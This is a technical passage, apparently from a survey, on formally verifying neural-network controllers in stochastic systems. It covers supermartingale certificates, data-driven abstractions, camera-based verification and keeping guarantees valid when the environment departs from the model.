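A reach-avoid supermartingale handles both halves of a common task, which are to reach a target and to avoid danger on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), and their later method for splitting a journey into stages uses it for each stage. To guarantee success with probability at least ρ, a nonnegative function V must satisfy:

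- V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V ≥ 1/(1 - ρ) at every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever V < 1/(1 - ρ), the expected value of V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

For the proof, we stop each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 - ρ). Until then V falls by at least ε per step on average. It starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, and the run stops with probability 1. When it stops, the expected value of V is still at most 1. The probability that V has reached 1/(1 - ρ) is therefore at most 1 - ρ. Every other run has reached the target without passing through an unsafe state.

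Suppose the cart starts within 0.5 of the centre and has to come within 0.25 of it despite the gusts. The function V = 4x² is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 outside the safe stretch, and outside the target its expected value falls by at least 0.028 per step. This guarantees that the cart reaches the target without leaving the safe stretch with probability at least 75 percent, with no time limit. The true probability is much higher, because it takes at least two gusts to push the cart out of the safe stretch from where it starts.

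### Training a network to be the certificate

For a more complicated system, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. Abate uses the name "neural proofs" for an approach that trains a neural network to be V. Training alone proves nothing, since it uses only a sample of states, so a learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever an inequality fails.
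2. The verifier checks the inequalities over the whole state space.
3. If they all hold, V is a valid certificate and the proof is finished.
4. If not, the verifier returns states where they fail, and the learner trains again with these added.

Only the verifier has to be sound, so the search can be as unreliable as training usually is. If the loop never finds a certificate, the result is unknown. If the learner also adjusts the controller while training V, the proof applies to the adjusted controller, not the original.

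Verifiers use several techniques. An SMT solver can search directly for a state that breaks an inequality. Branch and bound computes bounds on V over boxes of states and splits the boxes where the bounds are too loose. A third technique checks V at the points of a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the functions can change, to cover the states in between.

Suppose the engineer uses the grid check on the cart to confirm that V = x² rises by at most 0.02 per step. The true maximum is 0.017175, which leaves a margin of about 0.0028. The expected rise changes by at most 1.605 per unit of x, so a check at one point covers everything within about 0.0018 of it. Covering [-1, 1] takes around 570 points, and checking them proves the bound for every position in that range, which testing 570 points alone would not do.

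A certificate removes the need for a graph of cells, but checking it can still require a grid of points. Six variables at the same spacing would need 570^6 points, or about 3.4 × 10^16. Checking more finely only where the margin is small reduces the number of points, but it still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Logarithmic certificates

High probabilities make the grid problem worse. A guarantee of 99.9999 percent requires V to climb from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at the nearest unsafe state. Such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The network then only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The condition on the next step becomes

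log E[exp(V(x'))] ≤ V(x) - ε,

where E is the average over disturbances. This is stricter than asking V itself to fall on average, because exponentials give more weight to rare jumps to high values. The smaller range more than makes up for this. In one of their examples, with a target of 99.99 percent, the grid could be over 60 times coarser along each axis.

Badings and colleagues also found tighter limits on how steep the networks can be. The usual method multiplies one limit per layer, which assumes that every layer can receive its worst input at once. Their method gives more weight to the units that affect the output most and accounts for the part of a ReLU that behaves linearly. For a small example network, this reduces the limit from 10 to 4.

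They compared their method with their own implementation of the 2022 approach. The controllers and certificates were networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes, and a success required at least eight of ten random seeds to finish. These are the highest probabilities proved on the tasks with two state variables, with average times:

| Task | 2022 approach | Logarithmic certificates |
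|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9%, 699 seconds | 99.9999%, 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999%, 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 80%, 721 seconds | 99.9999%, 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 80%, 252 seconds | 99.9999%, 137 seconds |

With three variables, the new method proved 99.9999 percent for one system in under eight minutes and 99.99 percent for a planar robot in under seven. With four variables, it proved 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but for only five of the ten seeds. It also worked on most controllers from four other training algorithms, although no single choice of settings worked for every task.

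### Putting the proof into the training

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine the learner and the verifier. They divide the state space into cells, bound the certificate's conditions over every cell, and train the network to reduce the sum of the worst violations. When this sum reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate check is needed. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that have plenty of margin.

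The systems run in continuous time with continuous random noise, and the task is again to reach a target while avoiding danger. The following results are for one family of systems, geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the state. All have a guaranteed success probability of 95 percent:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
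| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method that checked the network after training ran out of memory with three variables, at 434,186 cells. The new method went two variables further, but each added variable still multiplied the cell count by 5 to 12. Training also takes longer when the motion is harder to bound. For a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, training the controller and its certificate together took 23 hours.

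For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replaced the cells with random samples and adjusted only the last layer of the network. With ten variables and a million samples, this took 94 seconds. The certificate indicated a success probability of 99.9994 percent, but this is a weaker guarantee than the cells provide because it depends on the certificate's conditions holding in every state. The method shows with 99.9999999 percent confidence that they fail in at most 0.013 percent of the states, measured by how often the sampling would pick them. A controller might steer many runs through those states, so the probability of failure could be higher than 0.013 percent.

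The proofs that cover every state stop at four or five variables, which is also about where a single grid becomes impractical. Reach-avoid certificates still have an advantage over finite models on long tasks, because their guarantees have no time limit and errors from bounding don't build up from step to step.

### Checking hardware with small neural networks

Certificates have outperformed established model checkers on digital circuits, whose states are finite but too numerous to list. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) verify properties written in temporal logic, such as "the buffer is full again and again". They first build an automaton that runs alongside the circuit and recognises violations. A run of the circuit violates the property exactly when the automaton can visit certain marked states infinitely often.

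The certificate is a ranking function on the combined state of the circuit and the automaton. It never rises, and it falls by at least 1 whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. Its values are whole numbers with a lower limit, so the automaton can visit marked states only finitely often, and no violating run exists. In one example, a controller fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. While the automaton follows a run in which the buffer supposedly never fills again, the ranking function counts down the steps until the buffer is full.

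They trained networks with only 8 and 5 units in their two hidden layers on random runs of each circuit. They then rounded the weights to whole numbers, which keeps the arithmetic exact, and had an SMT solver look for any single transition that breaks the rule. The solver handles numbers as the circuit does and needs no grid. On 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with five hours per task, the results were:

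| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Best commercial model checker | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

The method solved none of the ten tasks for a video controller design because training got stuck before removing every violation. On a simple transmitter design, the other tools finished in under a second, while this method took minutes. Training needed counterexamples from the solver on only four tasks, and training was faster than the final check on 97 percent of tasks. A failed search doesn't produce a faulty run of the circuit, so engineers still need other tools to find bugs.

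### Turning a value function into a proof

Random systems need a different certificate for properties that never end. Temporal logic properties reduce to conditions of the form "if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". For the office robot, A could be every moment at which a visit to an office is due, and B the visits themselves. A Streett supermartingale proves such a condition. It is a nonnegative function whose expected value

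- falls by at least a fixed amount from states in A but not in B;
- never rises from states in neither set;
- may rise from states in B.

If the system kept visiting A without ever returning to B, the function would have to fall below zero.

Reinforcement learning already computes something similar, a value function, which estimates how much reward a controller will collect, giving less weight to later rewards. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, give a reward of 1 whenever the system is in B or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again. The value then rises on average as the system approaches a rewarded state. They proved that the largest possible value minus the actual value is a Streett supermartingale if the controller satisfies the condition with probability 1 and the average waiting time for a reward from states in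 A has an upper limit. A second version of the reward needs only the specification and doesn't require knowing which states the system can never leave.

This could replace a difficult search for a certificate with a routine part of reinforcement learning, followed by a check. However, the experiments used only a finite grid world, where the value function can be computed exactly, and learned values might not be accurate enough. For a waiting time of H steps and a discount factor γ, the theorem guarantees a fall of only (1 - γ)γ^(H-1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this is about 0.0000004 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a tiny error in the network could break the certificate.

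### Are certificates more conservative than abstractions?

Gracia and Lahijanian say that barrier certificates give looser guarantees than abstractions and often cover only a limited number of steps. The comparison by Laurenti and Lahijanian explains where this difference comes from. They treat both methods as approximations of the same calculation. Let r_k(x) be the exact probability of failing within k steps from x. It equals 1 at unsafe states. At safe states, r_0 is 0 and, for k ≥ 1,

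r_k(x) = E[r_(k-1)(x')].

Solving this exactly would require a calculation at infinitely many states. An abstraction keeps one number per cell, based on the worst state in that cell. A barrier method instead starts from a function V that is at least r_0 everywhere and replaces all later changes with the single constant c.

Smaller cells reduce the first kind of error. Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that an IMDP's bounds converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. They assumed that transition probabilities change smoothly with the state and that each interval runs exactly from the lowest to the highest probability in the cell. Intervals built from reachable sets are wider, so they don't meet the second condition. Barrier methods have no general convergence guarantee, because a better V doesn't remove the error from using one c everywhere.

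They tested both methods on a point that starts within 0.25 of the centre and moves at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true probability that it stays in [-1, 1] for ten steps is 98.84 percent.

| Method | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.1% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 82.75% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 83.86% |
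| Barrier, neural network | 80.2% |
| IMDP, 20 cells | 75.1% |
| IMDP, 100 cells | 97.5% |

The polynomial bounds stopped improving at degree 12. A fine grid was clearly better, but the 20-cell grid did worse than every barrier except the quadratic one. The claim that certificates are more conservative therefore holds for this kind of barrier when the grid can be fine enough, which is often not possible with many variables.

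The claim also doesn't apply to every certificate. Reach-avoid supermartingales have no cT term, and they have been used to prove probabilities of 99.9999 percent. A certificate can also depend on the number of steps left. The bounds that robust value iteration computes for the cells are such a certificate, because each is at least the expected value of the next. Abate points to results showing that for some classes of certificate, one always exists when the property holds, but it may still be hard to find or to represent with a small network.

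### Proofs with several kinds of step and a small checker

In a footnote to *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple expands on his idea of combining several kinds of argument in one proof. He expects to need a new language for proof certificates. Some steps in a certificate would be neural networks that serve as reach-avoid supermartingales, others would use branch and bound, and others would resemble tableaux, which split a logical claim into cases until every case ends in a contradiction. A small, fast program would check every step.

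His other examples of proof certificates are LFSC and Alethe, two formats in which SMT solvers can record why no solution exists. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each naming the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on. LFSC lets the user define the rules, including short programs that carry out calculations, and one general checker applies them. With either format, bugs in the solver don't put the result at risk, because a checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. This matters for neural networks because the tools that verify them sometimes return wrong answers.

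For the cart in gusts, a mixed proof could have four parts:

1. The claim that V = x^8 rises by at most 0.0012 per step on average.
2. A division of [-1, 1] into small intervals, with a bound on the rise in each.
3. A solver's proof that the network's action is -0.7x in each interval, which removes the dependency problem.
4. The general theorem that the risk is at most V(x_0) + cT, proved once and reused.

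The checker would confirm that the intervals cover the whole safe stretch, redo the arithmetic and check the solver's steps. It wouldn't need a record of how anyone found V or chose the intervals. An error in either of those steps could make the proof fail but couldn't make the checker accept a false claim.

The guarantee then depends on the checker. Dalrymple wants its trusted core to be small and efficient, and contrasts it with Agda and Metamath, which are at opposite extremes. Agda, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, has a rich logic that takes a lot of code to check. Metamath's checker does little more than substitute symbols, so it is easy to trust, but its proofs are very long. Dalrymple also wants people to verify the checker in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean. He thinks this avoids an endless chain of checkers, because people can carry out that proof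 by hand.

Existing tools don't yet work this way from end to end. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses the tool Vehicle to pass facts about neural networks from specialised solvers to a theorem prover. The prover doesn't check those facts, so the final proof is only as reliable as Vehicle and the solvers. Solvers that output proofs, and theorem provers that can check them, have recently been developed. According to the paper, Vehicle is expected to incorporate both.

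## Building the coarse model from data and camera images

Every method so far started from equations for the environment, but an engineer may have only a simulator whose code no solver can analyse, or recordings of a real machine. The engineer can still run the system many times, note where it goes, and build the coarse model from those samples. Controllers that steer by camera raise a related problem, because nobody has a complete equation for the images a camera will produce.

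### Estimating a probability from samples

Suppose the engineer knows how the cart moves but not how often gusts arrive. The cart runs for 1,000 independent steps without a gust. If the gust rate is p, the probability of this is (1 - p)^1000. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If the gust rate were above 0.3 percent per step, 1,000 steps without a gust would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The engineer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.3 percent. This confidence describes the procedure, in the sense that if many engineers each collected their own data, at most 5 percent of them would get a false bound. An engineer with a single data set can't tell whether its bound is false.

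A guarantee based on data therefore has two numbers, a bound on the probability of failure and a confidence in that bound. If the true gust rate is 1 percent, about ten gusts will appear in 1,000 steps. For exactly ten gusts, the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 1.83 percent for the rate. Using 1.83 percent instead of 1 percent in the five-cell model raises the bound on the probability of failure within ten steps from 1.08 to about 2.1 percent when starting in the upper half of D, and from 0.089 to about 0.30 percent when starting in C.

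A coarse model can contain thousands of intervals, and the proof needs all of them to be correct. The usual solution, which the factored model of Nazeri and colleagues also uses, is to divide the permitted chance of error among the intervals. With 10,000 intervals and a total of 5 percent, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.000005. The upper bound on the gust probability after 1,000 steps without a gust then rises from 0.3 to 1.2 percent, and returning it to 0.3 percent takes four times as many samples. Proving that an event is very rare takes far more data. Showing with 95 percent confidence that gusts arrive in at most one step in a million takes about three million steps without one.

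### Covering the states that nobody sampled

Each sample starts from one state, but the coarse model has to cover every state in the cell, which data alone can't guarantee. If the cart's network had a fault between 0.93 and 0.94, samples from the rest of D would not reveal it. Every method in this field therefore relies on an assumption about how smoothly the motion varies.

The most common assumption is a Lipschitz bound. It requires that, under the same disturbance, two states a distance d apart have successors at most L × d apart, for a known constant L. For the cart, L = 0.5. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a software tool that builds an IMDP from this constant and a simulator, without using the equations of motion or the distribution of the noise. For a cell P and one action, it works as follows:

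1. Start the simulator from many states in P and record where each run goes next.
2. Around each recorded successor, draw a ball whose radius is L times the distance from the starting state to the furthest point of P. Under the same disturbance, every state in P leads into this ball.
3. Bound the probability of moving to each cell Q as in the earlier IMDP calculation, but with counts in place of known probabilities: the balls inside Q give the lower bound, and those that touch Q give the upper bound.

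Suppose the cart moves from 0.7 to 0.4. The point of D furthest from 0.7 is 1, which is 0.3 away, so the ball has a radius of 0.15 and covers [0.25, 0.55]. It overlaps both C and D but lies inside neither, so it raises both upper bounds and neither lower bound. With smaller cells, the balls shrink and more of them fit inside a single cell.

The 95 percent confidence doesn't cover L. If the fault between 0.93 and 0.94 exists, L = 0.5 is false and the guarantee is invalid, however many samples there are. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining L from expert knowledge or from a worst-case analysis of a model with unknown parameters. An engineer can also estimate L from observations, but only under further smoothness assumptions. Part of the work is easier when the learned controller is fixed, because the engineer can use the network's weights to bound how steep it is.

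Even after 1,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability of reaching a cell that no sample reached is still at least 0.37 percent. This is slightly higher than the 0.3 percent above because Clopper-Pearson splits the permitted error between the two ends of the interval. The tool's pendulum example has a grid of 200 by 200 cells, so a worst-case calculation could assign a lot of probability to cells the pendulum never reaches. Badings and colleagues therefore take two separate batches of samples. They use the first to choose a box of likely successor cells and the second to compute the intervals. If a ball from the second batch extends outside the box, it counts towards the upper bound on failure. The tool can also bound the probability of landing in a block of neighbouring cells, which helps when a ball crosses a border between two cells of the same block.

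*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier version of this approach on a car with two position variables. The car had to reach a goal through a maze-like arena, with noise in its speed and steering. The grid had 144 cells, each divided into nine subcells, without which the guarantees were vacuous. There were 121 possible control inputs, and the data set of 200 million random moves provided about 1,275 samples for each subcell and input. Building the model took 72 minutes, and solving it took less than a second. The whole model is correct with at least 95 percent confidence.

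These 200 million moves and DARSY's samples both come from simulation, so the guarantee applies to the simulator. Extending it to a real car would require either data from the car or evidence that the simulator matches the car.

### Scenario methods, Gaussian processes and neural abstractions

Scenario methods suit the common case where an engineer knows how a system moves but not how its noise is distributed. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) presents one that turns noise samples into probability intervals without assuming any particular distribution. For the cart, the engineer would know that x' = 0.5x + w and record values of w. Because the noise doesn't depend on the position, the engineer can use the same 1,000 values for every cell, whereas the Lipschitz method needs new samples in each one. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With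 Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) adds a loop that collects more samples when the intervals are too wide.

*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) applies its method to a drone flying through turbulence. In low turbulence, the computed controller steered the drone along a short, narrow path to the target. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) extends the intervals to cover uncertainty about the model as well as random noise.

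Bahmani and colleagues point out another advantage of knowing the motion. When the motion is known and linear, the scenario method gives a stable IMDP, in which the adversary can't reduce the probability of a possible move to zero, so their faster algorithms for endless tasks apply. The method for fully unknown motion can give probability intervals that include zero, which require the slower game-solving methods.

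Gaussian process regression learns the motion itself by fitting a function to the data. It gives each state a prediction and a standard deviation, which is larger where data are sparse. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) includes bounds on the prediction error in the abstraction, so that existing verification tools can solve it. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) develops this into a framework for temporal logic properties. If the error is at most 0.05 throughout D, for example, the range of the cart's next positions from D widens from [0.15, 0.6] to [0.1, 0.65], which is still safe. Like the Lipschitz method, the error bound depends on an assumption about how smooth the motion is. Exact fitting suits thousands of samples rather than millions, because its running time grows with the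 cube of the number of data points.

A neural abstraction starts from equations that are known but too complicated for a verifier. The engineer trains a small network to imitate them, using the same loop of learner and verifier as for certificates. Training ends when a solver proves that the network and the equations differ by no more than a chosen error at any state. This error then becomes an extra disturbance. Suppose an uneven track adds 0.05 sin(3x) to the cart's motion. The function 0.5x imitates the new motion with an error of at most 0.05, so the total disturbance is at most 0.15 and the next position is at most 0.65 from the centre. The proof covers every state, so it holds without a statistical confidence level, but it requires the equations because the solver compares the network with them.

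| Method | What the engineer must know | What the data provide | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with a Lipschitz bound | the constant L | moves from every cell | holds with a stated confidence if L is right |
| Scenario method | the equations of motion | values of the noise | holds with a stated confidence |
| Gaussian process | how smooth the motion is | moves from scattered states | holds with a stated confidence if the smoothness assumption is right |
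| Neural abstraction | the full equations | training points only | holds for every state |

### Distilling a policy into a small model

In reinforcement learning, the observations may be too complex for any hand-made grid, so policy distillation also learns the grid. One network, the encoder, assigns each observation a short code of, for example, ten bits, giving 1,024 possible codes. A second part uses the current code and action to predict the probability of each possible next code, and a simplified policy learns to imitate the original from the code alone. The codes and predicted probabilities form a finite model that an ordinary probabilistic model checker can analyse.

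This result is useful only with a bound on how far the small model differs from the real system. At each step of a real run, compare the true probabilities of the next code with the model's, and take the largest difference over all sets of codes. Call the average of this difference d. The probability of success within T steps then differs between the two by at most

T × d,

provided the codes also determine which states are safe and which are goals. With d = 0.001 and T = 100, a model that predicts 99 percent success guarantees only 89 percent.

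An engineer can estimate an upper limit on d by averaging, over recorded moves, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the code that followed. Estimating this average to within 0.001 with 95 percent confidence takes up to about 1.5 million independent moves. The estimate can be far too high when the system is random. If two codes are equally likely to come next and the model correctly gives each a probability of one half, the estimate is 0.5, although the true error is zero.

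The guarantee applies to the simplified policy, which would have to replace the original network. Another weakness is that d is an average over the places the policy usually visits. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, cites research showing that such models can be learned with a measurable error, but calls current estimates conservative and often static. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it.

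### Why raw pixels cannot be gridded

There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible black-and-white images of only 16 by 16 pixels. No computer could list them, and almost all of them look like static. The environment model would also have to specify which image follows which.

Verification methods avoid this by keeping the grid on the physical state, such as the vehicle's position and heading. They then need a model of which images the camera can produce in each state. With this model, the camera and the network act as a single controller that maps the state to an action, so the earlier methods apply. This leaves the question of how well the image model matches a real camera.

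### Computing the image from geometry

The camera image of a simple scene can be computed from geometry. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model an aircraft approaching a runway, which they reduce to two straight lines. After a change of coordinates, they can write an ideal pinhole camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights. They connect this network to the controller, which has two layers of 128 units, to form one network that maps the aircraft's state to the controller's action.

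They divided the transformed state space into 16^3 = 4,096 cells. They first used a model checker to find how far the action within a cell may differ from the action at its centre before the proof fails. A neural network verifier then checked that the actual difference stays within this limit. This check took an average of 76 seconds per cell, so checking all 4,096 cells one after another would take about three and a half days. They report that the controller avoided one specified unsafe region for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers only two seconds of flight. The images were 16 by 16 pixels without noise, and the method becomes harder to use as the number of pixels grows.

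In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) earlier did something similar for LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. They split a robot's workspace so that within each part the readings are a linear function of position plus a constant.

A camera allows a different shortcut, because a small movement may leave every pixel unchanged. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to verify a model of a road-following drone. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles. Two camera positions produce the same image if every visible corner falls in the same pixel from both and the same edges cross the border of the picture. The network therefore chooses the same action throughout a region of such positions, so running it once per region is enough.

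Their algorithm divides the starting positions into these regions, moves each one forward one step, checks for collisions, and divides the result again. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A second version merges regions that lead to the same action into one larger shape. This can add positions the drone never reaches, so when the larger shape hits an obstacle, the algorithm traces the collision back to check whether it is real.

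The drone's network receives images of 49 by 49 pixels and chooses left, straight or right. The drone had to travel 9.5 metres through 17 synthetic scenes with up to 786 edges, usually starting within a cube one centimetre wide. Across 18 combinations of scene and starting region, the results were:

| Version | Proved safe | Found a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every region separately, 30-minute limit | 2 | 7 | 9 |
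| Merged regions, no limit | 11 | 7 | 0 |

The longest proof took 40 minutes. In the most complex scene, a solver timed out on the full one-centimetre cube of starting positions, so Habeeb and colleagues proved safety for a quarter of it. Covering a starting region of one cubic metre would take a million proofs, one for each one-centimetre cube.

The model also treats the drone as a single point that always faces the same way, and it assumes nothing else moves. These limits may be fixable, but sensor noise is a deeper problem. Two photographs taken from exactly the same position usually differ in some pixels, so a real camera has no regions where every image is identical. The proofs apply to rendered scenes, so evidence about real ones has to come from experiments. Habeeb and colleagues cite a test-track study by Fremont and colleagues in which 93.3 percent of runs that were safe in simulation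 were also safe on the track.

### Learning an image generator: aircraft taxiing

Geometry can't easily describe shadows, worn paint or changing light. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes and extends a different approach that Katz and colleagues took in 2022. In the example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the image, and a fixed formula converts them into a steering angle.

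Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. They reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale, and kept the generator small enough for a verifier to handle. The generator and the controller together form one seven-layer network with four inputs. To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, they used a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 cells.

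The later study repeated this analysis with its own method and varied how often the controller acts:

| Actions per second | Cells from which the aircraft verifiably stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

More frequent steering should make an aircraft safer, so the fall to zero comes from the abstraction. At 100 actions per second, the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres between actions, but each cell is more than 15 centimetres wide. With each action, the coarse model can put the aircraft back at its cell's outer edge, from where it may cross into the next cell, so up to 100 of these errors can build up every second. The continuous method avoids this by rounding to whole cells once per time step instead of once per action.

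To analyse continuous control, the study replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin based on samples. It then used two neural network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to prove that the margins were large enough. They left about 80 percent of the cells undecided, even with a 12-hour limit for α,β-CROWN. In a few other cells, they found errors that exceeded the margin by about 5 percent. Widening all margins by 10 percent lowered the continuous result only from 84 to 83 percent, but the verifiers' results remained similar. The 83 percent result therefore depends on sample-based margins that remain unproved for most cells.

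Even if every margin were proved, the result would apply only to generated images. Nobody has shown that the generator can produce every image a real wing camera might capture, and two numbers can't represent all combinations of weather, glare and objects on the runway. A verifier can't check this coverage, because there is no mathematical description of the real images to compare with the generator.

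### Measuring the perception error instead

Another approach leaves the images out of the model and describes only the error in the network's estimate. If the cart's camera network is off by up to e in its position estimate, the earlier calculation for an imprecise sensor bounds the next position by 0.6 + 0.7e, so the cart stays safe as long as e is at most 0.57. This gives a contract between two components, in which the perception network must keep its error to at most 0.57 and the controller must keep the cart safe whenever it does. The controller's part of the contract has a complete proof that doesn't involve pixels.

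The first half needs evidence from real images. If an engineer tests the network on 1,000 independent labelled photographs and every error is below 0.57, then with 95 percent confidence the contract fails on at most 0.3 percent of such photographs. Adding this rate over ten steps gives at most a 3 percent chance of a violation during a run, even if glare lasts several frames and causes errors to occur together.

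The engineer can also estimate an error rate for each cell and add it to the IMDP, so that the network's wrong estimates are treated like gusts. This helps when the network's accuracy varies by location, because a single overall rate could hide a concentration of errors near the edge of the track.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise earlier abstractions of perception because researchers tested them only on samples, without a formal guarantee that they represent the real perception system. That is accurate, but these methods can at least use photographs from the machine's own camera, whereas the geometric proofs apply only to idealised drawings. The statistics are valid only if the photographs resemble what the machine will meet in use. A thousand consecutive video frames from one sunny afternoon contain much less information than a thousand independent photographs, and they provide no evidence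 about fog.

### Verifiable world models that keep learning

The methods above build a model once and then verify it. Delgrange proposes "foundation world models", which an agent would keep updating and reuse for many tasks, with formal verification throughout. The proposal has four components:

- converting a formal specification into the reward that the agent learns from;
- verifying the policy during training instead of only afterwards;
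- continually measuring how far the model can be trusted in each region;
- having a language model write new models for unfamiliar situations, which a model checker then tests.

Existing work supports some of this. Delgrange cites models with a measurable error, proofs that certain temporal logics can be learned efficiently from data, and methods that combine verified controllers for small tasks into a controller for a larger one. There are also results on safe policy improvement, in which an agent accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one under every model consistent with the data. Theorems now extend this to deep networks, but Delgrange notes that they don't yet come with practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

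The rest is a research agenda describing how the components might work together, and the paper does not test a complete system. It appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Nobody has yet shown error estimates that stay valid as an agent changes its behaviour and explores new places, or a single model that supports verification across many tasks.

In Delgrange's example, when a robot finds a corridor blocked, a language model revises the specification and writes a new model of the warehouse as a short program. A model checker can prove that the program satisfies the specification, but not that it describes the warehouse accurately. If the program leaves out the forklifts, the proof succeeds and the robot may still hit one. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. Without a separate test against real data, this could favour programs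 that are easy to verify over accurate ones, and revised specifications that demand less than the original.

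## Keeping a guarantee valid when the environment departs from the model

A proof covers only the behaviour that its model allows, and a real road is an open environment, which nobody can list completely in advance. It can depart from the model in several ways:

- Objects appear that the model has no variable for, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.
- Other agents adapt. Drivers may learn that a cautious robot car always gives way, and start cutting in front of it.
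- Conditions drift as tyres wear or the wind picks up.

A model mismatch is any real behaviour that the model does not allow. Estimating the model carefully from data before deployment doesn't prevent mismatches, because the environment can change afterwards.

### What a changed gust rate costs

In the five-cell model of the cart, gusts arrived at 1 percent of steps, and the probability of leaving the safe stretch within ten steps from C was at most 0.089 percent. Suppose the cart moves to a windier site, where the rate is 5 percent. The recursion becomes

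t_k = 0.05 + 0.95 c_(k-1)

c_k = 0.05 t_(k-1) + 0.95 c_(k-1)

After ten steps, the bound from C is about 2.1 percent, 24 times the original. The gust rate rose only fivefold, but the bound grows roughly with the square of the rate because leaving from C takes two gusts in this model.

The new figure is only an upper bound, but the old one is now false. A cart that starts in C above 0.4 leaves if gusts hit in both of the first two steps, and that alone has a probability of 0.25 percent. Every step of the original proof was correct, but its assumption about gusts does not hold at the new site.

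### Stating the operating conditions

The simplest defence is to write down the conditions the proof assumes and use the machine only where they hold. Carmakers call this description the operational design domain. For the cart, it would include the largest ordinary disturbance, the size and rate of the gusts, and a working motor.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give a fuller example. Their safety layer for a car guarantees that the car stops before hitting an obstacle, provided that:

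- every obstacle is stationary;
- the obstacle is tall enough for the LiDAR to detect at that distance;
- the car stays below a speed limit calculated from the detection range;
- the sensors and brakes work.

They argue that the guarantee also covers motorways with separated oncoming traffic, because an obstacle that moves away leaves more room to stop. But a car that cuts in just ahead could leave too little room. They describe crossing traffic as an open problem. A computer can enforce the speed limit, but ensuring that nothing ahead will move is much harder.

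### Widening the model

Engineers can also prove the property for a larger set of environments. The cart's original safety proof assumed disturbances of at most 0.1. But halving the position brings the cart within 0.5 of the centre, so the same proof holds for any disturbance up to 0.5.

The model can allow any gust rate from 0 to 5 percent and let the rate change at every step. The worst case is a 5 percent rate at every step, so the ten-step bound from C is 2.1 percent. This bound holds at both sites, but at the calm one it is 24 times higher than necessary. It also covers only the changes the model includes. A gust of 0.7 would still be outside the model, and we can't fix this by allowing every possible disturbance, because then we couldn't prove any guarantee.

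### Monitoring the assumptions

A run-time monitor checks whether the assumptions still hold while the machine operates. Seshia and colleagues propose designing for such monitoring from the start, an approach they call introspective environment modelling. The designer looks for assumptions that suffice to prove the property and that the machine can check efficiently. Ideally, these are the weakest such assumptions, so that the machine can work in as many environments as possible.

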